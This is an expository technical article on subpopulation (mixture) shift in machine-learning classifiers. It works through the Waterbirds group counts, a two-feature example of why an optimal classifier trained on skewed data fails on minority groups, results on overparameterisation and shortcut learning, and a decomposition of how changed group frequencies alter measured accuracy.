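# Mixture shift: what happens to classifiers when group frequencies change between training and evaluation

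## Groups, mixtures and spurious correlations

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or patient records, into classes. Mixture shift, which most papers call subpopulation shift, is a change between training and evaluation in how often each kind of case occurs, while the cases within each kind stay the same. It matters because a classifier can do well on common cases by using a shortcut that fails on rare ones, and these failures barely lower its overall accuracy until the rare cases become common.

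### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds (all the other birds). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

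Class and background together make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total, with 56 in the smallest group. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models, lists the counts for all four groups. The shares and ratios below are calculated from those counts.

| Group | Training images | Training share | Test images | Test share | Test share ÷ training share |
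|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% | 0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% | 10.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% | 0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% | 9.5 |

The two mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, go from 5% of the training set to half of the test set. The class proportions hardly change, with waterbirds making up 23.2% of the training images and 22.2% of the test images. The test set, which papers often describe as balanced, is balanced within each class but not across the four groups, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1.

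### Attributes, core features and groups

The attribute here is the background, a property of the input other than the one the classifier should detect. A group, or subpopulation, is a subset of the data, usually all the examples that share one class label and one attribute value. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, which indicate the class in every group. Data can have more than one attribute. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) models data with N two-valued attributes, one of which always matches the class, so there are 2^N possible groups.

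Group labels identify the group each example belongs to. Waterbirds comes with them because its makers chose every background. In most other datasets someone has to add them by hand, and Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, consider this feasible for only a small number of examples in most real settings.

A minority group is one that is rare in the training data, whatever its share at evaluation. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are therefore a minority group, even though no group in the test set is larger. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) instead counts as minority every example in which the attribute points to the wrong class. Both definitions pick out the same images in Waterbirds, but they can differ in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is gender. Rudner and colleagues put women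 without blond hair at 44% of that data and blond men at 1%. If being a woman is taken to indicate blond hair, the second definition makes the largest group a minority.

A spurious correlation is an association between attribute and class that holds in the training data but need not hold at evaluation. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, tests the first part of this definition by asking whether the probability of the class given the attribute differs from the overall probability of the class. The background in Waterbirds passes this test, since 23.2% of all training images show a waterbird, compared with 85.2% of those with a water background. The test would also admit attributes that are not spurious, such as webbed feet, which are a good reason to predict "waterbird". The background is spurious because its association with the class can disappear in new data. Passing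 the test does not show that a trained model uses the attribute, which *UNMASK* treats as a separate question.

Ordinary training does not discourage such use. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss (a numerical penalty for error) over the training examples, and 56 images out of 4,795 have very little effect on that average.

### The mixture formula and its main assumption

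Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples inside group $g$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe training and evaluation data as weighted sums of the same group distributions:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{eval}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the mixture proportions, meaning each group's share of the data, and each set sums to one. In the order of the table, Waterbirds has α = (0.730, 0.038, 0.220, 0.012) and β = (0.389, 0.389, 0.111, 0.111). Mixture shift means that α and β differ while every $P_g$ stays the same. Whoever trains the model usually does not know β.

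All reasoning about mixture shift assumes within-group stability, meaning that no $P_g$ changes. The most useful consequence of this assumption is that new group proportions do not affect a fixed, trained classifier's expected accuracy $a_g$ in any group $g$. Its overall accuracy on the evaluation data is $\sum_g \beta_g a_g$, the form that *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) uses for a model validated on one population and deployed on another. New proportions change only the weights $\beta_g$ in this sum, so overall accuracy can fall substantially even though the classifier is no less accurate in any group.

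Because overall accuracy depends on β, researchers also report summaries that do not. Mean group accuracy is the unweighted average of the $a_g$, which equals the accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest $a_g$. Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy on Waterbirds by weighting the group accuracies by the skewed training proportions, so their average is not the fraction of test images that the model gets right. Their training method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest loss over a stated set of possible data distributions. Their set contains every possible mixture of the groups, so the highest loss is always the loss on a single group.

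Within-group stability can hold exactly in a simulation. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) train on four groups with shares of 45, 45, 5 and 5%, test on the same groups at 25% each, and keep the distribution inside each group fixed. Waterbirds comes close, because the same cut-and-paste procedure produced its training and test sets. With field data, stability largely depends on how finely the groups are drawn. "Waterbird on land", for example, includes both pelicans and mallards. If a new collection had more pelicans and fewer mallards, and the classifier was less accurate on one than the other, its accuracy in that group would change even though the group's name and share stayed the same. Kim and colleagues point to recent work that allows for uncertainty inside groups as well as between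 them.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians had named several kinds of change between training and evaluation before mixture shift became a topic. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not. For example, a clinic may begin to see older patients, while a patient of a given age with given test results is as likely to be ill as before. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, as when influenza becomes more common but people who have it show the same symptoms as last year. Under concept shift, the relation between input and class changes, as when doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for hypertension and a reading that used to count as healthy no longer does.

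A change in the correlation between class and attribute is in general neither covariate shift nor label shift. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds pictured on water drops from 95% in training to 50% in evaluation. This rules out label shift, which requires the distribution of images within each class to stay the same.

Covariate shift takes a short calculation. For an image $x$ with background $a$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the bird is a waterbird:

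$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid x)}{P(\text{landbird}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{waterbird}, a)}{p(x\mid \text{landbird}, a)} \times \frac{\pi(\text{waterbird}, a)}{\pi(\text{landbird}, a)}$$

Here π stands for the mixture proportions, which are α in training and β at evaluation. Within-group stability keeps the ratio of the two densities $p$ the same in training and evaluation, but the ratio of proportions can change. In training, the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds is 1,057/184, or about 5.7, on water and 56/3,498, or about 0.016, on land. In the test set it is 642/2,255, or about 0.28, on both. Going from training to test therefore divides the odds of a waterbird by about 20 on water and multiplies them by about 18 on land.

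If the bird in a blurred photograph fits both classes equally well, the right probability for "waterbird" on a water background is 85% in training and 22% in the test set. On a land background, it is 1.6% in training and 22% in the test set. Under covariate shift, these probabilities would be the same in both sets, and under label shift, the odds would change by the same factor on either background. In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that the difference in log-odds between the two populations is zero under covariate shift, constant under label shift, and dependent on the attribute in their own model, which also assumes a form of within-group stability. For Waterbirds, the log-odds change from training to test by about −3.0 on water and +2.9 on land.

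Calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, also gets worse. A model that correctly assigns a probability of 85% to photographs like this one in training is badly calibrated on the test set, though the model has not changed.

Mixture shift can also be covariate shift or label shift in special cases. If every picture showed its bird beyond doubt, the class probabilities given the picture would be 0 or 1 before and after the change, which would formally count as covariate shift. A classifier that relied on the background would still lose accuracy. If only the class shares changed, and each class kept its mix of backgrounds, the mixture shift would be label shift. Mixture shift is harder to separate from concept shift, since some definitions of concept shift cover any change in the probability of the class given the input. The practical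 difference is that the labelling rule stays the same under mixture shift, so a mallard is still labelled a waterbird.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues sort mixture shifts by where the imbalance sits. They treat each input as core features $x_{\text{core}}$ plus attributes $a$, and factor the probability of a class accordingly:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

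They assume that the core-feature term stays the same between training and test, so a shift can hurt the classifier only through the attribute term or the class term $P(y)$.

With a spurious correlation, the attribute term is far above one in training for certain pairs of class and attribute, but equal to one at test. The model is then too confident in a class when an input has the attribute that accompanied that class in training. With attribute imbalance, some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not at test, and the model is less confident on inputs with the rare values. Class imbalance is the corresponding skew in $P(y)$, and it biases predictions towards the common classes. In attribute generalisation, the remaining type, some attribute values appear only at test. The mixture formula still applies, with a training proportion of zero, but there are no training examples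 from these groups to give more weight to. NICO++, an image dataset in the benchmark, has such groups.

Real datasets mix the types, and researchers can disagree about which types a dataset shows. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Yang and colleagues list it under attribute imbalance alone because few of its sentences contain negations, while Sagawa and colleagues use it as an example of spurious correlation between negation words and the label "contradiction". To compare datasets, the benchmark measures spurious correlation by the mutual information between attribute and class, scaled so that 1 means a perfect link. It measures imbalance by how far the frequencies are from uniform.

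The benchmark lists Waterbirds under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Its formal definition of class imbalance has classes that are unequal in training and equal at test, but the classes in Waterbirds are about equally unequal in both. CelebA also has imbalanced classes in training but hardly any class shift. Rudner and colleagues use it as an example of class shift, saying that blond people make up a larger share of the test set than of the training set, but by the counts in *SwordBench* their share is slightly smaller at test, at 13.3% compared with 14.9% in training.

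### Why minority groups become common at evaluation

Group frequencies often change because somebody designed the test set that way. Sagawa and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy on rare groups more precisely. With the training proportions, their test set would have held about 68 waterbirds on land instead of 642, and the standard error for a true accuracy of 70% would have been 5.6 percentage points instead of 1.8. They could choose the proportions only because they were making the images themselves; for CelebA they used the official split. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) gets a similar contrast by selecting from existing breast scans, so that tumour status is correlated with a feature such as ethnicity in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. Other test sets reverse the correlation. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes this reversal in Colored MNIST, a set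 of handwritten digits in red or green, where the link between colour and class runs the opposite way at test and the training minority becomes the majority.

Deploying a classifier at a new site has the same effect unintentionally. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rural clinic and a general hospital, whose patients differ demographically. But a new site rarely changes only the group proportions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* puts a tissue-image benchmark, with three hospitals in training and a fourth at test, in a separate category, domain shift. Slide-staining artefacts in that benchmark can change how images within a group look.

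Populations also change over time, though perhaps more slowly than benchmarks might suggest. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) divides South Korea's population into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. Between 2024 and 2025, the census distribution of Korean nationals moved by a total variation distance of 0.0127, so about 1.3% of people would have to switch cells to turn one year's mix into the other's. The distance between the Waterbirds training and test sets is 0.45, which makes it a severe test by this standard. Demographics change slowly, though, while the mix of illnesses in a waiting room can change within weeks.

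Finally, researchers look for hard cases. CounterAnimal, one of the datasets in *SwordBench*, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, separated into those with a usual background and those with an unusual one, such as polar bears on grass. Selecting by background is compatible with within-group stability, but selecting pictures because some model got them wrong is not. The pictures chosen from each group are then harder than the group as a whole, so accuracy on them will understate the model's accuracy on that group.

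## Why a skewed training set lowers accuracy on minority groups

A classifier can do badly on minority groups even when training works correctly. If an attribute matches the class in most of the training data, the most accurate classifier for that data uses the attribute. It therefore makes extra mistakes on the minority groups, where the attribute suggests the wrong class. Small samples and the way neural networks learn can further widen the accuracy gap between groups.

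### The log-odds of the best classifier

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and each input consists of a core feature $x$ and an attribute $a$. Suppose also that the two are independent within each class, so that among waterbirds, for example, the background carries no information about the bird's shape. Yang and colleagues' factorisation of the class probability then turns into a sum, once we divide the probability of +1 by the probability of −1 and take logarithms:

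$$\log\frac{P(+1\mid x,a)}{P(-1\mid x,a)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)}}_{\text{core feature}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid +1)}{P(a\mid -1)}}_{\text{attribute}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(+1)}{P(-1)}}_{\text{class shares}}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of class +1, which is positive when +1 is the more probable class. The best possible classifier therefore predicts +1 when the sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. Under within-group stability, the core-feature term is the same in every mixture. The other two terms depend only on the mixture proportions, and a skewed training set affects even an ideal classifier through them.

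### A two-feature example

Suppose the two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common, so the class term is zero. The core feature is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1, and the attribute equals $y$ in 95% of cases. The two majority groups, in which the attribute matches the class, then each make up 47.5% of the data, and the two minority groups each make up 2.5%.

For these normal distributions the core-feature term is $\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$. An attribute of +1 is 19 times as likely in class +1 as in class −1 (0.95 against 0.05), so it adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the log-odds. An attribute of −1 subtracts the same amount. The total is

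$$2x + 2.94\,a.$$

A classifier that used only the core feature would predict +1 for $x$ above zero. The attribute moves this threshold by half of 2.94, or 1.47. The best classifier therefore predicts +1 for $x$ above −1.47 when $a=+1$, but only for $x$ above +1.47 when $a=-1$.

The accuracies follow from the normal distribution. For class +1, the core feature $x$ has mean 1 (class −1 is the mirror image). In the majority group, the best classifier for the training data is right if $x$ exceeds −1.47, which is 2.47 standard deviations below the mean, so it is right 99.3% of the time. In the minority group, $x$ has to exceed +1.47, which is 0.47 standard deviations above the mean, so the classifier is right only 31.9% of the time, worse than random guessing. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 84.1% of the time in every group.

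The classifier still has the lowest error that any rule can reach on this mixture, because it chooses the more probable class for every input. For example, when $x=-1$ and $a=+1$, the core feature favours class −1 by about 7.4 to 1, and the attribute favours class +1 by 19 to 1. Together they favour +1 by about 2.6 to 1, so a classifier that used only the core feature would be wrong in 72% of these cases.

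Among 10,000 examples from the training distribution, the best classifier and the core-only classifier disagree on about 1,704. The best classifier is right on 1,443 of these, all majority examples whose noisy core feature points to the wrong class. The core-only classifier is right on the other 261, all minority examples. Overall accuracy is 96.0% for the best classifier, which uses the attribute, and 84.1% for the core-only classifier. More training data from the same mixture would not help the minority, since it would only bring a trained model closer to the best classifier's thresholds.

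*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion beyond this simple setting, for models with many input dimensions. It proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data.

The loss in minority accuracy depends on the noise in the core feature. If its standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the same attribute would move the threshold by only 0.37, and minority accuracy would be 89.7%, compared with 97.7% for the core feature alone. The attribute is equally informative in both cases, but a less noisy core feature leaves less uncertainty about the label. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a related result for linear classifiers on normally distributed data when the minority groups are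 missing from training. Worst-group error rises as the classifier's weights align more closely with the spurious direction and falls as they align more closely with the core direction.

### Why the gap cannot shrink as the majority grows

In general, if the attribute matches the class in a share $\rho$ of the training data, it contributes $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to the log-odds and moves the threshold by half that amount. The table shows the results for five shares, with thresholds rounded to two decimals.

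| Majority share in training | Threshold moves by | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy on the training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 75% | 0.55 | 93.9% | 67.4% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 98.2% | 46.0% | 93.0% |
| 95% | 1.47 | 99.3% | 31.9% | 96.0% |
| 99% | 2.30 | over 99.9% | 9.7% | 99.0% |

Accuracy on the minority group drops below 50% once the majority group makes up more than about 88% of the training set. Accuracy on the training mixture rises as the majority share grows, so the decline isn't visible from that figure alone.

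Kim and colleagues prove that the direction of this effect does not depend on normal distributions. They pool the groups in which the attribute matches the class into one distribution, $P_1$, and the mismatched groups into another, $P_2$. Their assumptions are as follows:

- Class and attribute each take the values +1 and −1, and the two classes are equally common within $P_1$ and within $P_2$.
- The training distribution is $\rho P_1 + (1-\rho)P_2$, with $\rho$ at least 1/2 and below 1.
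- Training chooses from a fixed set of classifiers. Every classifier $f$ in it has a finite average loss, or risk, on each distribution: $R_1(f)$ on the majority and $R_2(f)$ on the minority.
- For each $\rho$, some classifier $f_\rho$ in the set attains the lowest possible training risk, $\rho R_1(f) + (1-\rho)R_2(f)$, and training finds it.

Under these assumptions the correlation between attribute and class is $2\rho-1$, and the gap $R_2(f_\rho)-R_1(f_\rho)$ never decreases as $\rho$ rises.

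The proof needs only two inequalities. Write $D(f) = R_2(f)-R_1(f)$ for the gap, so that the training risk becomes $R_2(f)-\rho D(f)$. Take two majority shares $\rho < \rho'$, and let $f$ and $f'$ be the best classifiers for them. Since $f$ is best at $\rho$ and $f'$ is best at $\rho'$,

$$R_2(f)-\rho D(f) \le R_2(f')-\rho D(f'),$$
$$R_2(f')-\rho' D(f') \le R_2(f)-\rho' D(f).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the $R_2$ terms, and rearranging what remains gives

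$$(\rho'-\rho)\,D(f) \le (\rho'-\rho)\,D(f').$$

Since $\rho'-\rho$ is positive, $D(f)\le D(f')$, which is the result.

The minority risk also cannot fall. If $f'$ had a lower minority risk than $f$, it would also have a lower majority risk, because its gap is at least as large. Then $f$ could not have been the best choice at $\rho$. By the same argument, the majority risk cannot rise.

The argument applies to any two groups and any loss. It does not depend on how the attribute works or on the balance between the classes, which matter only for the correlation formula. The gap cannot shrink, but it can stay the same. If the core feature identified the class without error, one classifier could be perfect on both groups, whatever their shares of the training data. The gap would also stay the same if the set of available classifiers contained none that used the attribute.

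The result also concerns the signed difference between the two groups' risks. If the minority is the easier group to classify, a growing majority share can bring the risks closer together before driving them apart. Kim and colleagues therefore add the condition that the risks are equal at $\rho = 1/2$, which ensures that the absolute gap cannot shrink either. The two-feature example meets this condition by symmetry.

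The proposition also has limited application to large neural networks, because it compares exact minimisers of the risk over whole distributions, whereas these networks minimise their loss on a finite sample. A large network can bring its training loss close to zero in every group, and then we cannot use its training gap to estimate the gap on new data.

### What a small minority sample adds

The ideal classifier knows the distribution inside each group, but a real one has to learn it from examples. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask how far any algorithm could get with few minority examples, even if it knew which group each example belonged to. They measure excess risk, the test error above the lowest achievable error, on a test set split equally between majority and minority. Their lower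 bound applies to the best algorithm facing the hardest problem in a broad class of smooth distributions:

$$\text{excess risk} \ge \frac{1}{600\; n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. Eight times as many minority examples would halve the bound, but adding majority examples would not change it. This is because the classifier has to determine, at each input, whether the majority or the minority distribution is denser. Even with perfect knowledge of the majority distribution, it would still have to estimate the minority density from the minority examples.

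The bound shows how excess risk scales, but its value is too small to be useful. For the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, the formula would give an excess risk of just 0.04 percentage points. The bound covers the case where the groups are the classes themselves and there is a single input feature. Chatterji and colleagues prove the same rate for groups that share a labelling rule but have little overlap in their inputs. In an experiment on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, adding minority images raised accuracy sharply, while adding majority images raised it slightly at best.

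Kim and colleagues' simulation shows how scarcity affects TabPFN, a neural network that classifies a row of a table by comparing it with labelled training rows. TabPFN gives each training row an attention weight, and its predicted probability for a class is the total weight on that class's rows. With training groups of 45, 45, 5 and 5%, a typical test row from a majority group put 97% of its weight on training rows from its own group. A typical minority row put 23% on its own group, which is well above the group's 5% share of the data but leaves most of the weight on rows from other groups. At this training mixture, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was about 31% and its mean group accuracy about 66%, averaged over 50 runs.

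### Features that are easier to learn

In the two-feature example, the attribute is useful because the core feature is noisy. But neural networks can depend on an attribute that is easier to learn than the core feature, even when the core feature is perfectly reliable.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network. Each input is a string of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The class is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the class, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the spurious attribute, which equals the class in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the data, and the remaining numbers are noise. A classifier that learned the XOR rule would make no mistakes in any group and would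 not need the attribute.

The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide its training into phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the attribute comes to match the sign of the unit's contribution to the output.
2. Once the signs match, the two weights reinforce each other, and the attribute's weight grows exponentially until it dominates every other feature.
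3. The attribute now classifies the majority examples correctly by a wide margin. Under the logistic loss used here, an example that the network already gets right with confidence has little effect on the weights. Learning slows, and the XOR feature stays suppressed.

As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of the analysed training run tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Without the attribute, the same number of examples would have been about enough for the network to learn XOR, so the failure cannot come from a shortage of data for the core task alone.

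However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the minority share $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. When the share stays constant, only the analysis of the early phases still applies. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that in this case the network eventually learns XOR, using separate sets of hidden units for the core feature and the attribute, without unlearning the attribute. For a dataset like Waterbirds, whose minority share is fixed at 5%, the theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the network learns the shortcut first than to the claim that it still relies mainly on the shortcut at the end of training.

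*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a related difference between groups in another simplified model of early training. It tracks each example's margin, which is how far the model's score lies on the correct side of the boundary. The change in the margin always slows for majority examples, but it can speed up for minority examples in which the attribute is strong enough relative to the core feature. When it slows in both groups, it slows more for a majority example than for a minority example with features of the same strength.

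### Memorisation and larger models

A model with enough parameters can fit every training example, including those that its general rule gets wrong. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects minority groups. The study increased model size well past the point of zero training error, which is what "overparameterisation" means here. Instead of ERM, its main experiments used a training loss weighted so that every group counted equally, which is meant to protect the minority.

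The image networks trained on CelebA ranged in width from 1 to 96. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As width increased, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%. For Waterbirds, the models were logistic regressions fitted to between 1 and 10,000 random projections of image features from a fixed, pretrained network. The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 projections that still misclassified some training images. Among models with zero training error, the lowest was 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

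The large models fitted the minority images in training but failed on new ones from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, and explain it by counting how many examples each possible rule leaves to be memorised. In the two-feature example, the attribute alone gets 50 of the 1,000 training examples wrong, while the core feature alone gets about 159 wrong. A model that has to fit every example therefore has fewer to memorise if it relies on the attribute.

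They make this precise in a linear model with a large number of pure noise inputs. Each training example has its own pattern of noise, almost unrelated to the patterns of the others, so the model can correct its output on one example by putting weight on that example's noise without affecting any other. Every such correction adds to the squared size (norm) of the weights. When many weight settings fit the data perfectly, training approaches the one with the smallest norm that still classifies each example by a set margin. For $n$ examples in total and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared norms compare as follows:

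$$\text{attribute-based: at most } c_1 + c_2\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{core-based: at least } c_3\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

The $c$'s are constants. If the minority is a small enough fraction of the training data, the attribute-based solution has the smaller norm, and training selects it. The group weights make no difference here because they do not change which perfect fit has the smallest norm.

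Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is then at least two thirds, whereas a model without the noise inputs can stay below one quarter. The proof assumes extreme conditions. The minority can be no more than one example in 2,001 and must contain at least 100 examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000. In simulations, they also found the effect under milder conditions. With 3,000 training examples, a 90% majority and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they made the groups equal in size or replaced the spurious feature with noise, larger models did better on the worst group.

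Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, is another way to test this explanation because it keeps a large model from fitting every example. It lowered the worst-group error of the large models but raised their average error. On CelebA, a small model still did best. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that their explanation assumes the core feature is noisier than the attribute, and that a core feature could instead be accurate but complicated. The XOR problem is an example.

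### Later work on model size

The 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models do worse on minority groups applies to training that weights the groups equally, where larger models lost the benefit of the weighting. Under ordinary training (ERM), worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, so the finding does not show that larger models are worse for minorities in general.

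In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and text networks under ordinary training on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks. They compared pretrained networks, which had already learned from another dataset, with networks that started from random weights. Greater size did not hurt worst-group accuracy in any of these settings. For pretrained networks, it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but made little difference on CelebA. Replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one of the same family reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Networks that started from random weights did not improve with size on any of the datasets.

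In theory, whether overparameterisation hurts the minority also depends on the model. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) study regression, or predicting a number, when the relation between input and output differs between the majority and the minority. They show that overparameterisation always improves predictions for the minority in a model built on random nonlinear features, which resembles a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. In a plain linear model, it can make those predictions worse when the data contain little noise. They take this as a sign that linear models cannot adequately explain deep networks, which would weaken the linear theory of 2020.

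However, their set-up leaves out the mechanism that Sagawa and colleagues proposed. Inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so no attribute reveals an example's group, and the model cannot use one as a shortcut. Both results can be right, because their model must compromise between two relations it cannot distinguish, while the model Sagawa and colleagues describe can fit the majority through an attribute and memorise the exceptions.

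Larger pretrained models often have higher worst-group accuracy, but not always. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), which studies how pretrained networks adapt to data with spurious correlations, finds that overparameterisation can still harm worst-group accuracy, but that scaling up generally helps when the pretraining is suitable and the classes are appropriately balanced. *AGRO* (2022), which proposes a method for discovering error-prone groups, compares ordinary models of several sizes on MultiNLI. Larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap between the two did not change.

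## What new group frequencies do to measured accuracy

Under within-group stability, a fixed classifier's expected overall accuracy changes only when the mixture changes. Kim and colleagues express the change in accuracy as a product of three factors: how far the mixture shifts, how much accuracy differs between groups, and whether the mixture shifts towards the harder groups.

### The change in risk as a product

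Write $R_g$ for the classifier's risk in group $g$, with $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ as before. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate, and any rise in risk is an equal fall in accuracy. The change in overall risk is

$$R_{\text{eval}} - R_{\text{train}} = \sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g)\,R_g.$$

Both sets of shares sum to one, so the share that some groups gain is exactly what other groups lose. This amount is the total variation distance between the two mixtures, $d = \frac12\sum_g |\beta_g-\alpha_g|$. Let $R_+$ be the average risk of the groups that gain, weighted by their gains, and $R_-$ the average risk of the groups that lose, weighted by their losses. The sum then becomes

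$$R_{\text{eval}} - R_{\text{train}} = d\,(R_+ - R_-).$$

Since $R_+$ and $R_-$ are averages of group risks, both lie between the lowest group risk, $R_{\min}$, and the highest, $R_{\max}$. Their difference is therefore some fraction $A$ of the full range, with $A$ between −1 and 1:

$$R_{\text{eval}} - R_{\text{train}} = d \times (R_{\max}-R_{\min}) \times A.$$

Kim and colleagues call $A$ the alignment factor. It is positive when the mixture shifts towards higher-risk groups and negative when it shifts towards lower-risk ones. If the mixture does not change or all the groups have equal risk, overall risk does not change and they set $A$ to zero. Because $A$ cannot exceed 1, overall risk cannot change by more than $d$ times the range.

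With only two groups, when one group's share rises by $\Delta$, the other's falls by $\Delta$. If group 2 has the higher risk and its share rises by $\Delta$, overall risk rises by $\Delta(R_2-R_1)$, so $A$ is 1. If its share falls, $A$ is −1. With more groups, $A$ can take any value between −1 and 1.

The bound is useful when a paper gives only summary figures. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds and reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and an average of 97.3%, weighted by the training proportions. The distance between the training and test mixtures is 0.45, and the group accuracies can span at most 40 points, from 60% to 100%. The network's accuracy on the test images in their actual proportions can therefore be at most 0.45 × 40 = 18 points below the average, or at least 79.3%. The exact figure depends mainly on the network's accuracy on landbirds on water,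 whose share of the images rises by 35 percentage points from training to test, while the share of waterbirds on land rises by 10.

### From 5% to 95% minority cases

The two-feature classifier described earlier, which is the best possible for a training set with 95% majority cases, is right on 99.3% of majority cases and 31.9% of minority cases. (The minority figure is 31.84% without rounding the threshold, and the calculations below use that value.) If the minority is a share $m$ of the evaluation data, overall accuracy is $99.33 - 67.49\,m$ per cent. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the core feature.

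| Minority share at evaluation | Accuracy using the attribute | Accuracy using the core feature only | Majority errors per 10,000 cases | Minority errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 66 | 68 |
| 5% (as in training) | 96.0% | 84.1% | 64 | 341 |
| 22.5% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 52 | 1,534 |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 34 | 3,408 |
| 95% | 35.2% | 84.1% | 3 | 6,475 |

The error columns are for the classifier that uses the attribute. The core-only classifier has the same accuracy in both groups, so its range is zero and changing the mixture does not affect its accuracy. It is less accurate than the one that uses the attribute when the minority share is below about 22.5%, and more accurate above that. Even then, it is not always the best available choice, because at 95% minority cases the attribute is again a strong clue to the class, but in the opposite direction.

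When the minority share rises from 5% to 50%, there are ten times as many minority cases and therefore ten times as many minority errors. The overall error rate rises from 4.0% to 34.4%. The classifier is no more likely to make an error on any given kind of minority case, and it relies on the attribute no more than before.

Accuracy within a class can change when group frequencies change, because a class can contain several groups. In this example, accuracy on class +1 also falls from 96.0% to 65.6% when half of that class comes from the minority group. A hospital that tracked only the share of ill patients its classifier detected would see that share fall after such a shift, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier had got worse at recognising each kind of patient.

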